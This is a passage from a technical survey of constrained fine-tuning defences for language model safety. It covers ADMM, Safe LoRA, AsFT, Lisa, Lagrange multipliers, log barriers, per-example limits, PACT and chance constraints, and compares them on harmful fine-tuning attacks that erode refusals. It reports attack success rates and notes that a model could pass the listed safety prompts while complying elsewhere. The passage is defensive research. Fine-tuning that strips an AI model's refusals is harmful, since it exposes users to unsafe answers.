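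Lisa's safety state is nevertheless close to a projection. If z exactly minimises s(z) + (ρ/2)‖z − θ‖², then z is the projection of θ onto the set of weights whose safety loss is at most s(z), because any weights in that set nearer to θ would give a lower total. However, Lisa does not control the level s(z), which changes from cycle to cycle. A provider could turn the safety state into the projection above by starting from θ + u and varying the weight on s until s(z) equals c.

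If that took five attempts of 100 steps each, a cycle would have 1,400 steps instead of 1,000, plus the time to measure s on all 10,000 safety examples after each attempt. This would take far less compute than a separate fine-tuning run for every projection. But a hundred steps on small batches give only an approximate minimiser, so z might be feasible without being the nearest feasible point, and the convergence theorems would not apply.

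This ADMM version, the resources it needs and its behaviour on a real model are all inferences. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 for ADMM combined with safety fine-tuning, LoRA, reinforcement learning from human feedback or unlearning found no study that applies the full algorithm to the safety of a language model. The closest results, *BLADE* (2026) and *SAUL* (2026), use augmented Lagrangians for unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen training data. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) surveys constrained alignment and lists multiplier and interior-point methods, which the next section covers. A study could still exist under another name, such as Douglas–Rachford splitting, a close relative of ADMM.

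### Safe LoRA's alignment subspace

The difficult step in the ADMM version is projecting onto a set defined by the model's outputs. One way to avoid this is to replace that set with a region of weight space that is easy to project onto and hopefully contains mostly safe models.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, build such a region from two published versions of a model: the base version, which only continues text, and the chat version, which has had safety training. For each layer, let V be the chat weights minus the base weights. The method trains LoRA matrices in the usual way and afterwards replaces the change in a layer, ΔW, with

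V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW.

The method projects each column of ΔW onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Since LoRA writes ΔW as BA, projecting B is enough, and the result keeps its low rank. The method applies the projection only in layers where ΔW and its projection point in sufficiently different directions.

However, if V is square and invertible, the matrix in front of ΔW in this formula is the identity, so the projection leaves ΔW unchanged. The attention matrices that Safe LoRA adapts in Llama 2 are square, and a difference between two trained matrices will usually be invertible. Hsu and colleagues report an effect for this version, so their computed matrix cannot have been the identity. Rounding errors in the inversion could explain this.

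Most of their experiments use a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Computing it takes 0.009 seconds instead of 2.2. But it is not a projection, because applying it twice gives a different result from applying it once. For example, if V has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula multiplies the first direction by 1.79 and the second by 0.45. If the entries of V behaved like independent random numbers of typical size 0.001, it would shrink every change at least 250-fold, which would undo nearly all of the fine-tuning in the chosen layers.

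The results fit this reading. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on three data sets and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase:

| Fine-tuning data | Layers changed back | Attack success with LoRA | With Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | All | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 11% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
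| About 50,000 general instructions | Not stated | 86.7% | 6.7% |

When Safe LoRA treated every layer, it restored the original model's rate of 3.0%, and the general helpfulness score returned almost to its original value (6.34, originally 6.31). The dialogue result is more useful because treating only seven of the 64 adapted matrices removed most of the damage, while the summary score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. Much of the harm seems to have come from a few layers. For Llama 3, the method had to treat about 35% of the layers, and attack success fell from 20.6% to 10.3%.

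### The narrow safety basin

In *AsFT* (AAAI 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from the same difference between chat and base weights, which they call the alignment direction, d. They report that a model's weights can move much farther along d than in the direction of harmful fine-tuning before the model becomes unsafe. The distance is 13 times as long for Llama 2, 44 times for Qwen 2 and 67 times for Gemma 2. They picture the safe weights as a narrow basin that stretches along d.

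AsFT does not confine the model to this basin. It adds a penalty with a fixed weight,

f + λ‖the part of ΔW orthogonal to d‖²,

so the outcome is again a compromise. To get a hard limit, one could cap the orthogonal part at length r. If d is a single vector, the projection is cheap: keep the part along d and shrink the rest. With d = (1, 0) and r = 0.5, the change (3, 4) becomes (3, 0.5). (If d is instead the matrix for one layer, the formula is the same as Safe LoRA's and has the same trouble with invertible matrices.)

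Penalising only the part of a change orthogonal to the direction d is almost the same as penalising the total change. The cosine between d and harmful changes averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random changes. Yang and colleagues take the smaller number as a sign that harm lies in the orthogonal part, but both angles are within half a degree of 90. Because d is a single vector, even a random change has more than 99.99% of its squared length in the orthogonal part. The tiny component along d would also explain why penalising movement along d instead did nothing for safety.

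In the AsFT paper's tests on the chat version of Llama 2, with 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, AsFT had an average harmful score of 6.9% over four tasks, compared with 35.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, 14.5% for Safe LoRA and 10.8% for Lisa. It also had the highest average task score. As the data grew, Lisa's harmful score on news topics rose from 5.6% with 500 examples to 24.8% with 2,500, twice the 12.4% for training with no defence.

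### Retests by other groups

Lisa is still a standard baseline, used in 2026 in *Antibody*, *Safety Anchor* and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. *Safety Anchor* describes it as limiting the distance from the safe model. Lisa does so only indirectly, because its reference point moves in every cycle and many short moves can add up to a long one.

Entesari and Fazlyab, who were testing a rival method, made half of the fine-tuning data harmful and ran each defence from three random seeds. On school mathematics, the harmful scores and accuracies were:

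| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Lisa | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 53.2% / 29.0% | 35.8% / 13.5% | 34.8% / 13.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 62.2% / 51.7% | 50.1% / 25.8% | 52.9% / 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% / 17.5% | 89.4% / 35.5% | 84.8% / 42.7% | 77.8% / 17.3% | 79.6% / 20.5% |

With Lisa, the harmful score was between those of the starting model and the undefended model in all nine combinations of model and task. With Safe LoRA and AsFT, it stayed within five points of the starting model's score, but the models learned almost no mathematics here. This may be partly because the learning rate was a fifth of the one Yang and colleagues used.

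Keeping the weights near their starting values can at best preserve the safety of the starting models, which were not very safe. The initial training on safe answers had raised the harmful score of Llama 3.1 from 55.3% to 78.6%, and that of the larger Qwen model from 43.4% to 54.6%.

### Using such a region in ADMM

All these regions would fit into ADMM as the permitted set C, and none needs a fine-tuning run for its projection:

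| Permitted change to the weights | Projection | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Total length at most r | Shrink the change | Lisa's proximal term alone, which only discourages drift: 32.5% harmful, 87.0% accuracy |
| Columns in the span of V | One matrix product per layer | Safe LoRA, mostly with the faster formula: near the starting model, sometimes without learning the task |
| Part orthogonal to d at most r | Shrink that part | AsFT, as a penalty: 6.9% harmful on average in its own tests |
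| Nothing along a chosen safety direction | Subtract one component | SaLoRA: about as harmful as no defence |

SaLoRA, another of the methods that Entesari and Fazlyab tested, computes a direction from safety data and removes it from every gradient. On mathematics, its harmful scores were 65.6%, 71.0% and 89.5% for the three models, no better than with no defence. The fact that a projection is easy to compute therefore doesn't show that its constraint region corresponds to safe behaviour. *LSSF* (2026) reports that a low-rank "safety subspace" of the weights stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning. If so, a limit that keeps this subspace fixed could still allow models that no longer refuse harmful requests.

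Nobody has measured what share of the models in any of these regions is safe. The harmful scores describe only the models that one training method produced, and ADMM might find more harmful ones. Safe LoRA projects once, after training has ended, while ADMM continues to train after each projection. The next θ-update then makes up for what the projection removed, as in the earlier pruning example. When part of the customer's data is harmful, that update also restores the model's fit to the harmful answers.

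## Language model safety experiments with multipliers, barriers and per-example limits

The weight-space regions in the previous section are proxies for safe behaviour. Other methods constrain behaviour directly, as measured on prompts or answers, and need only one copy of the weights. If these methods already work well, a developer has little reason to use ADMM, which needs a second copy.

### Penalties against multipliers

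Ramirez and colleagues raise three objections to fixed penalties. The first section covered two of them, that there may be no weight that gives the right solution and that finding one can take many training runs. The third concerns accountability. A developer who relaxes a constraint has to change the level c, and everyone can see that the requirement has changed. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like ordinary tuning. A language model that should give no unsafe answers may then give a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody stated that trade-off. Multipliers added little training time, 5.2% in one experiment and 1.6% in another.

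Contrary evidence comes from computer vision, where simple penalties beat Lagrangian training in earlier studies cited by Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019) in *Constrained Deep Networks*. In one study, a network had to mark a region in an image, subject to limits on the region's size. A quadratic penalty on the excess did much better than a Lagrangian method by Pathak and colleagues. In another, on human poses, quadratic penalties also beat multipliers. Kervadec and colleagues suspect that multiplier updates interfere with gradient steps on random batches. The pose method also handled only a random subset of its constraints at each step, so a constraint that held at one step could fail at the next.

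These findings conflict less than they seem to. The vision studies used penalties of the form max(0, g − c)², which include the level c, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. Besides adding multipliers, Pathak's method kept a second set of outputs that satisfied the limits and trained the network to match them, much like the output copies described earlier for ADMM. Its worse results are therefore at least as much evidence against copying outputs as against multipliers.

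Kervadec and colleagues do not recommend penalties either. A quadratic penalty has no effect once its limit is met, so training can break one limit while repairing another and then alternate between them. A multiplier can still act at the limit. They propose a modified barrier, which outperformed the existing methods in their tests.

Hounie and colleagues compared three approaches on language models, using a fixed penalty, a single multiplier for a limit on the average, or one multiplier per example. The table shows the mean constraint loss in the worst 5% of test examples, and then the average task loss. Lower is better for both.

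| Task | Fixed penalty | One multiplier | One multiplier per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe prompts | 0.32 / 1.9 | 0.31 / 0.38 | 0.09 / 0.19 |
| Choosing when to call a tool | 16 / 8.2 | 18 / 7 | 9.4 / 7.5 |
| Ranking text passages | 105 / 33 | 120 / 42 | 2.4 / 8.2 |

The single multiplier was no better than the penalty in the worst cases. Its task loss was much lower on the safety task but higher on ranking. So letting training adjust the weight did not reliably improve the model, although it does let the developer specify a level. Giving each example its own multiplier made a much larger difference.

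### Why multipliers oscillate

Safe RLHF uses one multiplier to limit average harm. Training maximises a helpfulness score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* includes an example with two possible answers, one helpful but unsafe and the other safe but useless. The unsafe answer's probability p must not exceed 0.3, its value in the original model, and β is 0.05.

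The correct multiplier is λ = 1. For any fixed λ, the best p satisfies

p/(1 − p) = (0.3/0.7) · e^((1 − λ)/0.05).

This gives p = 0.76 at λ = 0.9 and p = 0.05 at λ = 1.1. A 10% error in the multiplier therefore turns a borderline model into a very unsafe or a very cautious one. λ keeps rising while p is too high, so it has overshot by the time p has fallen to 0.3. Then p falls too far and the cycle reverses.

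In the paper's test, the ordinary method diverged with a step size of 0.6 for both λ and p's underlying parameter. Near the solution, simultaneous updates spiral inwards if λ's step size is below β/0.21, or about 0.24, and outwards if it is above. Even at 0.6, the updates would spiral inwards if λ's update used the new p instead of the old one. The example therefore shows that multipliers need careful step sizes, but not that they fail in general.

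Without the KL term, simultaneous updates can diverge at any fixed step size. If one player maximises xy over x while the other minimises it over y, both using step size 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by 0.5% per step, or 145-fold in 1,000 steps. As with stochastic ADMM, convergence theorems for such methods often apply only to the average over all steps, not to the last model.

The paper's remedy is optimism, which means updating with a forecast of the next violation. If the violation was 0.3 at the last step and is 0.2 now, the multiplier update uses 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1, so λ grows more slowly before the model reaches the limit. The theorem assumes bounded scores, an original model that gives every answer a positive probability, and at least one model that meets the limits with some margin. If training can choose the answer probabilities freely, the last model converges to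 the solution at a linear rate. A real network only reaches a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates.

The experiment used Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 30,000 prompts with answers labeled for helpfulness and safety. The researchers deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make ordinary multiplier training unstable. The optimistic version still met the safety limit, while the ordinary version was less safe and less helpful. The optimistic version applied the forecast only to the multiplier, on a logarithmic scale, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

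Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien showed that optimistic multiplier updates are closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method. ADMM has the same kind of quadratic term and would also damp the oscillation if ρ were large enough and the updates nearly exact. But projecting the weights onto the set that meets a limit on average harm is itself a constrained training problem. A solver that uses a multiplier for this problem can oscillate too, so the split would move the instability into the projection.

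### Finding the multiplier before training

One can avoid oscillation by finding the multiplier first. Let r be the helpfulness score of an answer and h its safety score minus the required level. For a fixed λ, the ideal model gives answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · e^((r + λh)/β),

where π_ref is the original model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, used this formula to avoid alternating between model and multiplier, which they describe as expensive and often unstable. For each λ, the formula also gives the highest achievable value of the Lagrangian. Huang and colleagues prove that this value is a convex function of λ, so a simple search over a few numbers finds its minimum. The model then needs only one training run, with the multiplier fixed at the result.

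The weakness of the one-shot method is that the trained network does not match the ideal distribution, and the method has no step to correct the difference. For example, at the chosen λ, the ideal model might improve the safety score by 5 points, but the trained network by only 4.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, train the model at the current multiplier λ, measure the safety of the answers it generates, adjust λ and train again. They trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Each update of λ used answers to 600 training prompts. They took the first λ from the one-shot method and gave both methods the same number of passes through the data.

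The required improvement in the average safety score ranged from 3 to 9 points. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the low targets and overshoot the high ones, while the models trained with repeated updates came closer to every target. They were also more helpful at the same level of safety. With a target of 5, they produced fewer extremely unsafe answers, although a limit on the average score doesn't require this. The scoring models used in training also graded these results.

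A second experiment required a Llama 2 model to become both more harmless and more humorous. For most of the 14 pairs of targets, the results came close to the targets. Helpfulness improved by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the constraint violation. If the network can reproduce any desired distribution of answers to within an error ν, the trained model's constraint value differs from the ideal solution's by at most a constant times √ν. Making the bound ten times tighter therefore requires ν to be a hundred times smaller. Nobody has measured ν for a language model, and the constant can be large because it grows as β shrinks. When estimates are noisy and training is imperfect, the theorem applies to the best multiplier found during the run, which may not be the last.

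ADMM would also avoid the one-shot method's error, because it trains the actual network instead of relying on an ideal distribution. But repeated multiplier updates already avoid that error without compute-heavy projections, and in these experiments they took no more passes through the data than the one-shot method.

### Barriers and the feasible start

For a single limit, the barrier that Pauli and colleagues used on small classifiers becomes a log barrier:

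f(θ) − r · log(c − g(θ)),

where r is a small positive number. Take the earlier loss ½(θ − 3)² with the limit θ ≤ 1. The minimiser is 0.951 for r = 0.1 and 0.995 for r = 0.01. At 0.951, the barrier pushes back with a force of 2.05, close to the correct multiplier of 2, so the barrier finds the multiplier without a separate update.

At θ = 1.5, however, the formula requires the logarithm of −0.5, which is undefined. Training must therefore start strictly inside the limit. The standard way to find such a starting point is to minimise the largest violation first, which is itself a hard problem for a deep network. Kervadec and colleagues give this as the reason nobody had used standard log barriers in deep image networks.

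Even a safety-trained model may not be a feasible start for a barrier method. If a developer lists 12,000 harmful prompts and requires a refusal probability of at least 0.9 for each, a single prompt below 0.9 makes the barrier undefined. The starting models that Entesari and Fazlyab tested would have fallen well short of this requirement. If the limit applies to the average instead, a small batch can violate it even when the full data set does not, which leaves the barrier undefined for that batch.

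Kervadec and colleagues avoid this problem by extending the barrier as a straight line with slope 1/r from a point just inside the limit. Training can then start anywhere, but the barrier is no longer infinite. In the example, r = 1 gives a slope of only 1, and θ settles at 2, well over the limit. Training therefore has to lower r over time until 1/r exceeds the multiplier.

L3Ms, a method published by Dhillon, Shi and colleagues in 2024, uses log barriers when fine-tuning language models. Hounie and colleagues cite it as work on controlling answer length.

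ADMM's trained copy of the weights can start anywhere, because the projection brings the other copy inside the limit. For a cap on the weights, this fully solves the problem of finding a starting point within the limit. For refusals, the first projection must still find weights that meet the limit for every listed prompt.

### How large an exact penalty must be

An exact penalty adds w · max(0, g(θ) − c) to the loss. Unlike a quadratic penalty, it can hold the model exactly at the limit. In the same convex example, the loss pushes θ upwards with a force of 2 at the limit, and the penalty can push back with any force up to w. The minimiser is 1.1 if w = 1.9, just outside the limit, and exactly 1 if w is 2 or more. The force of 2 is the optimal multiplier, so w must be at least that large to hold θ at the limit.

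For nonconvex losses, this is only a local condition. In the 1 − x² example, the optimal multiplier is 1. With w = 1.2, the right answer x = 0.5 is a local minimum, because a small step over the limit raises the objective from 0.75. But training that starts at x = 1 stays there, and the objective there is lower, at 0.6, which is why the example needed w above 1.5.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* applies an exact penalty to average harm, which makes multiplier updates unnecessary. Its guarantee requires a large enough penalty weight w and a minimiser of the penalised objective, and nobody can confirm that a language model has reached one. Sampling noise also makes the penalty keep pushing a model that already meets the limit. If the true average harm is exactly at the limit c and the batch averages g vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of max(0, g − c) over the batches is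 about 0.04 instead of 0. A very large w makes this push stronger.

With ADMM, the developer would not have to guess the size of the multiplier, since u grows until ρu is large enough. The developer would have to choose ρ instead, and its threshold is also unknown, but a poor choice cannot push z over the limit if the projection is exact.

### One limit per example

A single multiplier gives every prompt the same weight, including prompts the model already refuses reliably. Hounie and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each prompt, so they can put more weight on prompts that remain below the limit.

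The safety experiment started from a seven-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 long instruction-following examples. It used 12,000 safety examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled for harm. The objective was to minimize KL divergence from a helpful but unsafe model. The trained model refused all the held-out unsafe prompts, and its helpfulness win rate fell by 5%. Models trained with an average limit or the other baselines reached the same refusal rate, but their win rate fell by 9%.

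On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate scoring model judged the answers:

| Training | Harmless answers | KL divergence on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 71% | 1.9 |
| Average limit | 53% | 0.37 |
| Stricter average limit | 78% | 5 |
| Limit on every example | 96% | 0.2 |
| Limit on every example, relaxed | 77% | 0.12 |

Tightening the average limit made more answers harmless but moved the model much further from the helpful reference. It also made the results unstable, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. In the ranking task, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger penalty did much to reduce the largest violations.

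These results are evidence against the worry behind *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the worst violation would dominate training and make it brittle. But that worry applies when some limits are impossible to meet, for instance because a label is wrong, so Hounie and colleagues also test a relaxed version that lets each prompt exceed its limit with a penalty proportional to the square of the excess. This makes the problem easier to solve, but the limits are no longer hard constraints. The last row of the table uses the larger of two penalty coefficients. With half that coefficient, only 60% of the answers were harmless.

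Hounie and colleagues approximated each minimisation with a few gradient steps. They found that the augmented Lagrangian worked better than a plain Lagrangian, and that their results hardly depended on the strength of the quadratic term.

ADMM would improve little on this method. The method's 12,000 multipliers take up 48 kilobytes at 4 bytes each, while ADMM's u alone takes 28 GB for a model of this size. Copying the refusal probabilities instead of the weights would avoid that memory use but has no clear advantage over this method (see the section on the ADMM updates).

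### Limits on safety tokens

A developer could also limit only the parts of an answer that matter most for safety. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful prompts to find the tokens whose probability safety training had raised most. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Raising the scores of the top 50 tokens in the base model cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the top 50 tokens increased the rate to 41.5%.

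Their method, PACT, adds a KL term that keeps the fine-tuned model's probabilities for these tokens close to a reference. Although they describe this as a constraint, it is a fixed penalty with weight 3 and no stated level. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on school mathematics, with 500 harmful examples among the 5,000. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, and accuracy on the mathematics test:

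| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.0% / 56.6% | 94.5% / 81.7% | 29.5% / 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% / 73.4% | 87.0% / 75.6% | 0.0% / 75.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% / 42.8% | 77.0% / 46.4% | 4.0% / 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% / 73.5% | 86.0% / 75.7% | 14.5% / 79.8% |

PACT prevented most of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. But attack success rates ranged from 0% to 29.5% with the same penalty weight of 3, which illustrates Ramirez and colleagues' point that a penalty weight does not set the level of the quantity it penalizes. Two of the models became safer than before fine-tuning and two became less safe.

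The title credits a few tokens, but another component may matter more. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference model has to predict each next token after an unsafe beginning, which weakens its own tendency to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the reference model makes without seeing the prompt. In a test on news topics, Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time:

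| Penalty | Attack success on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| KL term over all tokens | 73.0% |
| Only safety tokens | 69.0% |
| Weighted by importance | 51.5% |
| With predictions made without the prompt | 10.5% |
| With less mixing later in the answer | 13.5% |

Restricting the term to safety tokens accounts for only four points of the improvement. The largest drop came from the better reference. Wang and colleagues did not combine that reference with a term over all tokens, so the table doesn't show whether the restriction was necessary.

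To turn PACT into a hard limit, a developer would cap the KL term at some level c and replace its weight of 3 with a multiplier. The cap could not be zero, because PACT reweights the reference probabilities by importance, and even the original model does not match the reweighted probabilities exactly. ADMM would not make this limit easier to enforce, because the projection would be as hard as it is for a limit on refusals.

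### What the trade-off theorem bounds

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study how much safety or task performance fine-tuning must give up. They start with the constraint that the average loss on safety data must stay below a set level. Because the original safety data may be unavailable, the developer uses a substitute. The analysis also replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty of weight λ.

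They measure lost safety as how far the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. They bound it by a term proportional to 1/λ plus terms for the mismatch between the original and substitute data. The mismatch terms would remain even if λ were infinite. A developer who met the limit exactly with ADMM would still face this error, because it comes from the data.

The bound on lost task performance is

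λ · Σ D̂(x) · KL(μ̂(x) ‖ μ_f(x)),

where the sum runs over prompts that appear in both the safety and the task data, D̂(x) is the share of prompt x in the safety data, and μ̂(x) and μ_f(x) are the desired answers in the two data sets. If the data sets share no prompts, the bound is zero. The proof compares the trained model with one that gives the task answers on task prompts and the safe answers everywhere else, so it needs a network flexible enough to do both.

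Suppose both data sets contain only the same prompt, which is refused in 10% of the task examples and 90% of the safety examples. The best model refuses it with probability (0.1 + 0.9λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.8 for λ = 7. If the developer requires 0.8, the task loss must rise by 1.15 above its minimum, whether training uses a penalty, a multiplier or ADMM. The theorem's bound for λ = 7 is 12.3, more than ten times the actual increase.

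Both results are upper limits on the damage and do not prove that fine-tuning must cause any, so "fundamental" in the title is too strong. The constants can also be very large, because the proof requires a bound on how negative an answer's log-probability can be. A 100-token answer with a probability of 0.1 per token already has a log-probability of −230.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a Llama 2 model, but their "safety" data was Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and they did not measure refusals. The loss on Orca rose less when they used a substitute dataset whose answers came from GPT-4, as Orca's did, than when the answers came from an older model. Task performance fell least when they fine-tuned on code, which overlaps little with Orca.

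They also analyse a cap on the distance from the original weights. If the average safety loss changes by at most L_s per unit of distance within the permitted ball, fine-tuning under a cap of r can raise it by at most L_s · r. This bound holds for every model in the ball, including ADMM's feasible copy after each exact projection. However, L_s is unknown, the bound covers only an average loss, and projected gradient descent gives the same guarantee with one copy of the weights. The experiments used a penalty on distance instead of a cap, and it limited task performance more than the penalty on safety data did.

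### Guarantees and costs compared

| Method | Guarantee | Model it applies to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, as in PACT | None on the level reached | – | A new run for each weight tried |
| Optimistic multiplier | The last model ends near the solution, if the update errors are small | Trained model | Tuning the step sizes |
| One-shot multiplier | The average limit, up to an error of order √ν | Trained model | One run, plus a search for λ |
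| Repeated multiplier updates | The average limit, up to errors from ν, noise and imperfect training | Model for the best λ found | A round of training for each update |
| Log barrier | The limit at every step, given a feasible start, exact measurements and short steps | Trained model | Finding the start and measuring g at every step |
| Exact penalty | The limit at the best solution, if w is large enough | Trained model | Guessing w |
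| Augmented Lagrangian with a limit per example | The limit on the training prompts if training converges to a solution, which requires a large enough quadratic term | Trained model | One number per prompt, plus gradients for those prompts |
| ADMM with a limit on the weights | The limit after every exact projection | Feasible copy | Two extra sets of numbers as large as the weights |
| ADMM with a limit on refusals | Only what the projection's solver achieves | Feasible copy | The same memory, plus a fine-tuning run for each projection |

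## What a limit met in training says about unseen prompts

The methods above that constrain refusals all enforce the limit on a finite list of prompts, as measured by some loss or judge. A deployed model receives other prompts, and how well results on the list predict its behavior on them depends on the kind of limit, how the developer chose the list, and who sends the new prompts.

### Limits on the average, the share and every case

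A developer can limit the average harm, the share of prompts with too much harm (a chance constraint), or the harm on every prompt. The table applies one limit of each kind to three models that differ in how likely they are to answer each of 1,000 prompts harmfully.

| Chance of a harmful answer | Average at most 1% | At most 0.5% of prompts above 2% | No prompt above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | Met | Met | Met |
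| 100% on 5 prompts, 0% on the rest | Met | Met | Broken |
| 100% on 10 prompts, 0% on the rest | Met | Broken | Broken |

If users send all the prompts equally often, the first and last models do the same amount of harm. But anyone who learns one of the ten bad prompts can get a harmful answer from the last model every time.

As the first section showed, a limit on the average rise in the loss on safe answers also allows large rises on a few prompts, and it allows more of them when the loss falls on other prompts. If the loss falls by 1 on 90% of prompts and rises by 9 on the other 10%, the average change is zero, but the safe answers to those 10% become about 8,000 times less likely. If a quantity is never negative, a limit on its average does limit the share of prompts on which it can be large. For example, if the average is at most 0.005, the quantity can exceed 0.1 on no more than 5%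 of prompts.

### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Entesari and Fazlyab put a chance constraint on fine-tuning. Let Δᵢ be the rise in −log π_θ of the safe answer to prompt i since before fine-tuning. In their main experiments, Δᵢ may exceed 0.1, which makes the safe answer about 10% less likely, for at most 5% of the safety examples. They replace this count with a hinge like the one described earlier for unsafe answers:

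(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1)) ≤ 0.05.

A model that meets this limit also meets the original one. But because 1 + 10(Δᵢ − 0.1) equals 10Δᵢ, the constraint requires the average rise, with falls counted as zero, to be at most 0.005. This is still a limit on an average, which the method was meant to replace, although improvements on some prompts can no longer offset damage on others.

Let g(θ) be the left side minus 0.05, and η the learning rate. The corrected step from the first section moves θ by ηd, where d is the direction nearest to −∇f that satisfies

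g + η ∇gᵀd ≤ 0.

The method moves along d = −∇f − λ∇g, with the smallest λ ≥ 0 for which the next model meets the limit to first order. For example, if g = 0, −∇f = (1, 0) and ∇g = (1, 1), the ordinary step would raise g. The method sets λ = 0.5 and moves along (0.5, −0.5), which leaves g unchanged. It computes λ afresh at every step instead of accumulating it like a multiplier. The starting model meets the limit because every Δᵢ is zero there, so, unlike log barriers, the method does not have to search for a feasible start.

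Sampling noise weakens the guarantee, as noted earlier. Each batch has only ten safety examples, and a single prompt with a rise above 0.05 is enough to put it over the limit. Even with exact values of g and ∇g, the guarantee would cover only the 5,000 safety examples used in training. Entesari and Fazlyab prove nothing about unseen prompts, but they did test on 700 of them. They trained LoRA matrices on the half-harmful data from their comparison with Lisa and AsFT, 1,000 examples per task, with these harmful scores and accuracies:

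| Model | Harmful score before | Sentiment labels | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 34.0% / 95.7% | 34.0% / 92.7% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 53.9% / 95.7% | 53.6% / 90.2% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 77.6% / 98.5% | 78.5% / 92.8% | 79.4% / 26.8% |

The harmful score stayed within one percentage point of its starting value in all nine cases, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it by 11 to 29 points. Protection on the training prompts therefore carried over to new prompts from the same collection. The models also learned some mathematics, though the smaller Qwen model reached 63.3% without a defence. The 5% limit applies to degradation, not to the share of answers that were harmful, which ranged from 34% to 79%.

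It is less clear that the stated limit was responsible. On sentiment labels, the harmful score stayed between 30% and 32% as the permitted share was raised from 1% to 20%. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from safer models produced by the Antibody defence, the harmful score rose by 12 to 22 points in all nine cases, even though the limit was set relative to those models. They suggest that the loss on the listed safe answers misses part of the added safety, and that 0.1 may be too lax for these models. They do not report how many safety examples ended above 0.1, so the limit may not have been met, or it may have been met without protecting the refusals.

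The method doubles the time per step. A version that enforces the same constraint with a multiplier avoids most of the added time, but its harmful score was higher on mathematics (38.0% compared with 30.3%) and about the same on sentiment labels.

### How many training prompts a guarantee needs

Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, ask when a model trained under constraints on a random sample will also meet them on new data. They call a class of models learnable in this sense if, given enough samples, some procedure finds, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model whose task loss is within ε of the best value the constraints permit and whose constrained averages exceed their limits by at most ε. If a limit applies to every case, the model may violate it on cases with a total probability of up to ε, so on new data the limit becomes a chance constraint.

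If the losses are bounded and training solves the constrained problem exactly, it is enough to have a constant times

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

samples for the objective and for each constraint. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning without constraints needs a sample of the same order, so the constraints add little statistical difficulty.

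For neural networks, d typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. With d = 7 billion and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 70 trillion prompts, even before multiplying by the constant. With 12,000 prompts, as in the experiments of Hounie and colleagues, ε would be about 760, although a share cannot exceed 1. The bound is so loose because it must hold for every distribution and every model in the class, including one that has memorised refusals for the listed prompts and complies with everything else. The refusals on held-out prompts in those experiments suggest that fine-tuning a pretrained model usually does not produce such a model, but the theorem does not use this.

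Chamon and Ribeiro also prove a result for training with multipliers, under further assumptions such as convex losses and a network that can closely approximate every function in a convex class. They concede that its multiplier estimates often make the bounds uninformative. The method still did well on a small network that predicted people's incomes. When the network was trained without constraints, changing the recorded gender altered about 8% of its predictions. With a limit on every training example, the predictions were insensitive to gender in over 99% of test cases.

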